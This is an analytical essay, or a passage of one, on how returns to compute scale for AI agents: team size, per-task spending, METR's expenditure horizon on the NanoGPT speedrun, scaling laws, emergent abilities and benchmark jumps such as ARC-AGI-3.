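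Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total number of tokens as the single agent, so they measured the effect of splitting a fixed amount of compute among more agents, not the effect of doubling compute and giving the new agents their own budget. In the planning game, communication used up tokens that the agents needed for planning. With more tokens, the losses might have been much smaller, and a company could always leave the extra agents switched off.

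Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Once it succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents helped little or made results worse. An agent that succeeds 45% of the time can improve at most 2.2-fold, while one that succeeds 10% of the time can improve tenfold, and adding agents brings coordination overhead in both cases. As models improve, single agents will pass this threshold on more of today's tasks, but companies will presumably move their teams of agents to harder ones.

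The results on errors support using some compute for coordination. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, because nobody caught mistakes before they reached the final answer. Centralised teams, whose manager reviewed the work first, amplified them 4.4 times. The statistical model Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only about half of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of configurations that weren't used to fit it.

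### Ten thousand agents on one proof

People who expect a lot from large teams of agents can point to OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where speeds grow without limit, in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

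OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Nobody knows how a smaller team would have done on the same problem. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said in an interview that he had no evidence that it took 10,000 agents. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't made the comparison because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Understanding AI also quotes him as giving teamwork less than 10% of the credit and the model most of the rest. OpenAI described the unreleased model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

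Ord's range for λ gives a rough idea of how much time the extra agents may have saved. If that range applied to this run, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, and would have used a third to a half as many tokens. One agent working alone would have needed between one and six years, if it could have found the proof at all.

International Business Times, citing *Quanta Magazine*, reports that a smaller team of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to get a result on a different problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. We can't tell whether the larger team succeeded because of its size or because of the order in which the company tried things. OpenAI's agents also used about 170 billion tokens on the other problems they attempted, so the Navier–Stokes proof is the best result of a larger effort and probably overstates the average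 return.

### Speed or harder problems?

In an October 2026 review of the evidence, Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster but doubts that they can solve much harder ones. He finds that on hard problems, the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or something weaker. He contrasts this with forecasts of AI progress that assume far higher returns. In one, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and in another, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

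Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by Understanding AI, fit his view fairly well. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more brought much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Naam's logarithm and Ord's power law could both be right, because they measure different things. Ord measures how many tokens a single agent would need to match a team, while Naam measures how hard a problem the team can solve. Suppose a single agent gains five points on a test whenever it uses ten times as many tokens. If λ is 0.5, ten agents match one agent using about 3.2 times as many tokens, which adds 2.5 points. A hundred agents match one using ten times as many, which adds five. The score grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, even though their effective labour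 follows a power law.

Naam concedes that he has less experimental data than he would like and that his conclusion may change. At least one recent experiment challenges it. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents that had a shared folder and no fixed roles with the same number of agents working separately. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team did as well as about four times as many separate agents, and the advantage grew with team size. A team could also reliably solve one task that no agent solved alone, so communication let the agents do something that more time alone wouldn't have.

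Four communicating agents also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best human solution took 2,461 bytes, and the best from four separate agents took 3,160. But Park and colleagues found that separate agents could do better when compute was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. The communicating agents' growing advantage also doesn't mean that doubling a team doubles its results, because it is measured against separate agents, whose returns fall quickly. The largest teams in the main puzzle experiment solved only 8% of the tasks, against 4.6% for separate agents.

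### Agents that learn to work together

Most early teams of AI agents used models trained to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Research, whose engineers specified by hand the agents' roles and how many to start. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. If we treat the score as output, the elasticity of output with respect to tokens is about 0.5. Epoch AI expected developers to replace these instructions with training, so that agents would themselves learn how to divide a task and avoid interfering with each other.

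Noam Brown says that messages from other agents used to distract models, and that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had thought that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he says he was wrong and concludes that AI can learn to organise work too.

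This is a good reason not to treat the losses that Kim and colleagues measured as permanent. Training could plausibly reduce duplicated work and unnecessary messages. But it can't remove chains of steps that depend on each other, and agents that learn to agree may share more of their mistakes. Ord's estimate and Anthropic's tests are based on newer models than the Google and MIT study, and still show returns well below proportional.

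Small improvements in teamwork would matter a great deal at this scale. If better training raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7, a team of 10,000 agents would do more than six times as much work with no additional chips. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to know how quickly technology increases both the supply of research effort and our ability to use large amounts of it at once.

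## What more spending on a single task buys

The software company can let one agent use more compute on its task instead of starting more agents. The agent might reason for longer, run more tests, or abandon a bad approach and start again.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens agents could use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens. On a healthcare test, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the program it has written.

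People's results level off less than agents' do as spending rises. A software engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but that comparison is partly circular, since researchers usually define a task's length as the time people need for it. Tests that give agents and people the same open-ended problem are more informative. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points to two such tests, from 2024 and 2025, in which agents did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones.

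### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR defined a measure based on this pattern, called the expenditure horizon. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. If s_A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is people's improvement after spending the same amount, the horizon is the largest x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x).

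An agent's horizon depends mostly on how far it gets before it stalls, and very little on what it costs to get there. Suppose people need $2,500 to make a program 1% faster, and an agent gets the same speedup for $500 but then finds no more. Its horizon is $2,500, and using it saves $2,000. If the agent needed only $50, the saving would rise to $2,450, but the horizon would still be $2,500.

### Agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

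METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. All contestants use eight H100 chips but can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which took them about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than the hours the contributors reported. The result was about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, though METR doubts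 it would stay stable over a wider range.

The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the work behind the research papers that contributors borrowed from. It also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, that time would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records in the interviews took on average.

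METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had mistaken chance variation for progress, and their final programs were no faster than the one they started with. The other four models made real gains, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time the most, by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%.

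The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of these two models' ideas, and those ideas produced 50–60% of the speed-up. Some of the other ideas worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required quality. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. It also found a better way to load the training data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one".

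METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher human cost. At the horizon, the agent has gained as much as people would have for the same money, so dividing the horizon by the human cost of a 1% improvement gives the agent's percentage gain at that budget.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | Its gain at that budget | GPT-5.5's horizon | Its gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
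| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The gains show where the curve bends. Between $120 and $3,300, the elasticity of Opus 4.8's gain with respect to spending averages about 0.7. After that, more than four times the spending adds less than a tenth to the gain, so the elasticity is below 0.1. (The $14,400 figure lies beyond the limit for a run, so it extends the flat part of the curve.)

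Cheaper experiments would make little difference to the horizon. Even if Opus 4.8 had achieved its 1.44% at no cost, its horizon would be only $3,600 at METR's central estimate of human costs. METR concludes that agents working alone had so far contributed little to a contest that had taken about $250,000 of human labour. But the starting program already included some improvements made by AI, which left less for the agents to find, and the study didn't test people and agents working together.

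### Why a second run adds so little

Even when an agent achieves more than a person for $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain this by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the low branches. The first run picks most of the apples within reach, so a second run adds few.

In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

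R = h e^(−aA − pP) + (1 − h) e^(−pP).

Here h is the share within the agent's reach, A and P are the amounts spent on the agent and on people, and a and p are the rates at which each finds improvements. People can find any of them, but more slowly. The table shows an invented example in which the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same money. (With spending in thousands of dollars, a is 1 and p is 0.1.)

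| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone | Found with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

The agent's first $1,000 finds 25% of the improvements and its second finds only 9%. Its expenditure horizon is just over $5,000, but the company should switch to people well before that, when the next dollar buys as much from them as from the agent. The switch comes at

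A = (1/a) ln[h(a − p) / ((1 − h)p)],

which is about $1,790 in the example. By then the agent has done work that would have cost about $4,050 with people.

The model also predicts that a new agent brings a one-time gain. When people take over again, they start from a better point, but each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining inefficiency as before. The next gain from agents requires an AI model with a longer reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth in practice, because companies release new AI models often and human discoveries give agents more to work on.

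One result from early 2026 fits this account. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a similar training program. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, mostly adjustments to settings, which together shortened training by around 11%. By comparison, a single human idea in the NanoGPT contest, a new training procedure called Muon, cut training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon.

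The model doesn't determine how high the agent can reach, though. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as systematically solving the easiest of a long list of open problems. Six months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is very hard. The model also assumes that an agent's reach stays fixed during a run. An agent that learned from its failures or built on its own discoveries might keep improving for much longer.

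### Why low spending can hide high value

Steeply falling returns are compatible with a very valuable agent. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) models a company that gets value V = f(E) from spending E on an agent. The company maximizes V − E by spending until one more dollar brings exactly one more dollar of value, so f′(E) = 1. The elasticity of value with respect to spending is f′(E) × E/V, which at this budget equals E/V, the ratio of spending to value.

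For every $1,000 it spends, the company gets $10,000 of value if the elasticity at that budget is 0.1, but only $2,000 if it is 0.5. The same rule holds in the apple example, where spending $1,790 on the agent replaces $4,050 of human work and the elasticity is 0.44.

Cunningham infers that agents can be very valuable even when companies spend little on them, because agents do some tasks cheaply and can't do the rest at any price. If so, a small share of spending doesn't show that agents are unimportant. The calculation assumes that companies choose their budgets well and that the contributions of agents and people add together. The second assumption fails when agents make people faster.

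Spending on agents is no longer small in some places. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, twice the cost of an eight-hour day at METR's wage of $150 an hour. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months.

### Longer tasks or harder pushing?

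An agent can use more compute because a task is longer or because it needs more attempts to succeed. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the human cost. If an eight-hour task costs $48, the company is still paying 5%. But if that task is near the limit of the agent's ability and takes ten times as many attempts, it costs $480, or half the human cost. The company can keep giving agents longer tasks at 5% for as long as models can do them, but if the percentage keeps rising, it soon becomes cheaper to use a person.

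A longer task here means one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a company could easily divide the problems among many workers.

AISI's data suggest that token use can grow roughly in proportion to task length. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed scaled with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task twice as long therefore took 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which imply a much steeper rise. The sample includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out long tasks on which agents used many tokens and failed.

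Near a model's limit, costs rise much faster. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of models from 2025 to work out what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, which cost about 25 times as much despite being less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its limit.

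These agents also failed about half the time on tasks at their limit, and trying again doesn't always help. METR found that on tasks of roughly this length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Ord also found that models able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that the longest tasks AI can do are becoming less economical. The data are better evidence about the cost of pushing one model to do longer tasks than about the trend across models, because they cover only a few systems, the correlation is weak, and the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates. A newer model may also be able to do its predecessor's hardest tasks while its own costs still rise in proportion to task length.

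The essay *My picture of the present in AI* argues that, on work that is easy to check, AI agents can already often complete tasks that would take the best human experts many months, for much less than the experts would cost. It gives no cost data to support this, and the claim doesn't extend to work that is hard to check.

### What newer models do to the curve

A newer model might need fewer tokens for each task and so reach the same performance ceiling as the old model on a smaller budget. Alternatively, it might keep making progress at budgets where the old model had stalled. Only the second kind of improvement makes much larger budgets worthwhile.

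AISI has measured the length of cybersecurity task that models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 40 minutes to four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to 14 for the most capable models. The elasticity of task length to token budget is about 0.6 in both cases, so the returns are substantial but well below proportional. The gap between the models grew from 80 minutes to ten hours, but the ratio grew only from 3 to 3.5. The figures could be almost the same if the most capable models differed only in using tokens more efficiently.

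Results on individual tasks are clearer evidence that newer models can do more with a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared successive models on seven difficult tests. At larger budgets, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and they didn't consistently use fewer tokens. In cybersecurity, according to AISI, models began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual test settings around November 2025. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks.

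METR's study of the NanoGPT contest may therefore be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models, including all three, on a related contest to improve the procedure that adjusts a model's connections during training. Lower scores are better. The starting program scored 3,290, and the human record is 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the agents closed.

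| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made five times as much progress in a day as GPT-5.5 and then kept improving. Its returns still fell, since it gained only about as much in the next 7.7 days as in the first day. Opus 4.8, whose curve went almost flat in METR's test, more than doubled its gain between the first day and the third. How soon an agent stalls evidently depends on the problem and the tools as well as the model.

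These results don't give an expenditure horizon, because Prime Intellect reports agents' time and tokens but not what the human improvements cost. The agents' training data may also have included some of the human solutions. In earlier NanoGPT runs that started from a 2024 record, METR found that models had memorized later records and used them.

As agents improve, the horizon may stop being useful. METR notes that it has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget, and suggests instead comparing how much agents and people spend to reach the same result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

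## Do larger training runs raise capability smoothly or in jumps?

Researchers separate the effect of training compute from that of better algorithms and data by training a series of models the same way and changing only the scale.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how wrong its predictions of the next token are. It is high when the model assigned a low probability to the actual token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

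*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) added a floor to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly. If developers enlarge the model and its data in the best proportion, each tenfold increase in compute closes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor, so halving the gap takes about 90 times the compute.

These loss curves run over many orders of magnitude without a break, which is good evidence that something about the models improves smoothly. But loss is an average over all kinds of text. If a model acquired a thousand skills, each suddenly but at a different amount of compute, the average would still fall smoothly. A smooth loss curve therefore can't rule out jumps on particular tasks.

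### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for instance, could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. The paper calls such abilities emergent and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

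Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created the sudden rises. A sum earns no credit unless every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 curves became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

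Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with partial credit. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using only models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less.

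Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth improvement can lie behind a sudden rise in scores, but "mirage" is too strong a word because the sudden rise can still matter. A bank has no use for a sum with four of its five digits right, so the all-or-nothing score is the correct one for the bank.

### From 99% to 99.9%

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. Suppose the software company's agents need 1,000 steps to build a program, and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰.

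| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is barely noticeable on the short task, but it multiplies the success rate on the long one by about 8,500. The last column rises tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. Someone who watched only the long task would report a jump that they could have predicted by tracking errors per step.

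Whether the company's output also jumps depends on when it discovers mistakes. If it can test only the finished program, the 99% agent needs about 23,000 attempts for each success and the 99.9% agent fewer than three, so output per chip rises about 8,500-fold. If the company can instead test the work after every ten steps and redo only the faulty part, the 99% agent needs about 1,106 steps on average and the 99.9% agent about 1,010. Not counting the tests themselves, output per chip then rises by less than 10%.

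A jump in output is most likely in work that nobody can check until the end. Programmers can check much software earlier by testing its parts separately.

### Training compute and time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, corresponds to the last column of the table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for some well-known models. GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 four minutes, GPT-5 three hours and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks.

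In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) separated the effect of training compute from that of better algorithms by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training method. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute. A single exponent explained 91% of the variation within the families.

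The curve flattened slightly at the top and had no upward jump. Part of the flattening may come from Meta having trained its largest Llama model on the same text as its smallest. Correcting for this raised the explained share to 95%. But Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests, and two model families are a small sample.

We can estimate the exponent from historical growth rates. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Compute grew three- to fourfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew about twelvefold a year, which makes the exponent about 0.47. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute would roughly triple the time horizon.

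For the software company, cutting errors tenfold therefore takes about 130 times the training compute. Success on the 1,000-step program would rise from 0.004% to about 3% after the first tenfold increase in compute, 32% after the second and 68% after the third. That rise is steep, but a company could anticipate it.

On real tasks, success probably rises more gradually with training compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If the model were equally likely to fail at every step, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. Evidently some short tasks contain an obstacle the model can't get past, while some long ones don't. At the estimated exponent, raising success from 50% to 80% on tasks of a given length would take about 100 times as much training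 compute.

METR's tasks may be too forgiving. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that computers can score all of them and that a single mistake means failure in very few of them. Performance would rise more sharply on work where one error ruins the result than it does on METR's tasks.

Since 2024, time horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this growth partly to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. A separate straight line for reasoning models described those three best. It began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

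This is a real break in the trend, but it coincided with a new training method and much heavier use of inference compute. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, had no break. Larger training runs with the old methods might not have produced the same jump.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, they expect horizons to reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. This depends on their assumption that only the compute available for experiments limits progress in algorithms.

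### The step at Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while Opus 4.6 scored about 153. *Over eight months of progress in two* reads these scores off Anthropic's chart and notes that a gain this large had previously taken about six months. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it changed at Opus 4.6, but one new model isn't enough to tell which is right.

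Other measurements differ on the size of the jump. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's own index, which probably contains fewer coding tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software weaknesses, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, but found less evidence of a jump in discovering them.

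*Over eight months of progress in two* extrapolated a time horizon of 87 hours from the index. METR's own tests gave roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, but METR's tasks could not measure much beyond that.

Estimating the returns to compute requires knowing how much more of it Mythos used, but Anthropic hasn't published the figure. One outside guess of 10²⁷ operations would put Mythos on the long-run trend for large training runs. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Training a model that size would take five times the compute on the same data, or 25 times if the data grew in proportion.

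Before Mythos, Anthropic's index rose by about 16 points a year. If Anthropic's effective compute was growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for leading systems, each tenfold increase came with about 16 points. At that rate, five times the compute should have added about 11 points and 25 times about 22, but Mythos gained about eight. On these rough numbers, its gain was above trend only if it used less than about three times the effective compute of Opus 4.6.

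Anthropic credits human research for the advances it could identify. METR later investigated and also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, writes that the apparent jump at Mythos becomes a general acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The jump would show an ordinary return to compute if a much larger training run produced it, but would be little evidence about compute if better methods did.

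### ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose more dramatically on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, reports that in March 2026 people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models.

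Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on each level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, then squared, up to a maximum of 100%. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1%. The last column of the table undoes the squaring for OpenAI's models.

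| Model | Score on the standard setup | Actions per human action that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 1.2 |

The scoring exaggerates the improvement but doesn't account for all of it. From the first model to the last, the score rose 270-fold, while the number of actions fell only 16-fold. The action column is only illustrative, because it assumes that models finish every level equally efficiently, and the early models left most levels unfinished. Even so, the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is more than fourfold, and Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that only three months separated them.

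The test setup matters as much as the scoring. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a similar change. Neither gain took additional training compute. The models already had much of the ability, and the standard setup prevented them from using it.

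Developers may also have trained for this kind of puzzle once the format was public. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on these puzzles in July, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that this pattern fits training on similar games but doesn't prove it.

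Nobody outside the companies knows how much training compute changed between March and November. If effective compute grew at its usual rate of tenfold a year, it rose less than fivefold in those eight months. If that increase caused the rise from under 1% to 79%, the gain per order of magnitude of compute would be very large.

There is good reason to doubt that a larger training run caused the jump on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that an open-source system that can run offline won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Years of growth in pre-training compute also brought little progress on the original ARC test, from 2019, and models made real progress on it only when they began to reason before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that even in March 2026, the latest models still did poorly on the original test without that reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 results therefore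 show how suddenly AI can master a kind of task, but they are weak evidence that a larger training run alone would produce such a jump.

### Is intelligence the logarithm of compute?

In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If both claims hold, slow gains in capability can still produce fast gains in usefulness.

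If intelligence is I = a log₁₀C, where C is compute, and value is V = 10^(bI), then V = C^(ab), so the elasticity of value with respect to compute is constant at ab. If value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, as Altman believes, the elasticity should rise as compute grows.

His first observation depends partly on the choice of units. Anthropic's index rose in a nearly straight line for years while effective compute multiplied, so on that scale intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute. Across recent models, though, each gain of about four points on the index came with a doubling of the time horizon, so the same models improved exponentially when measured by time horizon. We can't determine by experiment which of these scales measures intelligence itself.

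Altman's view about value predicts that the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute will rise, which we can test roughly. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the elasticity did rise, from 0.51 to 0.67 to 0.90.

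But Todd also gives a more mundane explanation. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the average growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Customers also take time to adopt a new technology, and the companies were running many more copies of their models as well as better ones. The elasticity was still below 1, so these figures don't show that revenue grew faster than effective compute.

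Experiments by the economist Ali Merali avoid most of these problems by measuring what a better model adds to one person's work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models, assigned at random, or with no model. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators finished about 12% faster, received higher grades and earned 16% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed as the others.

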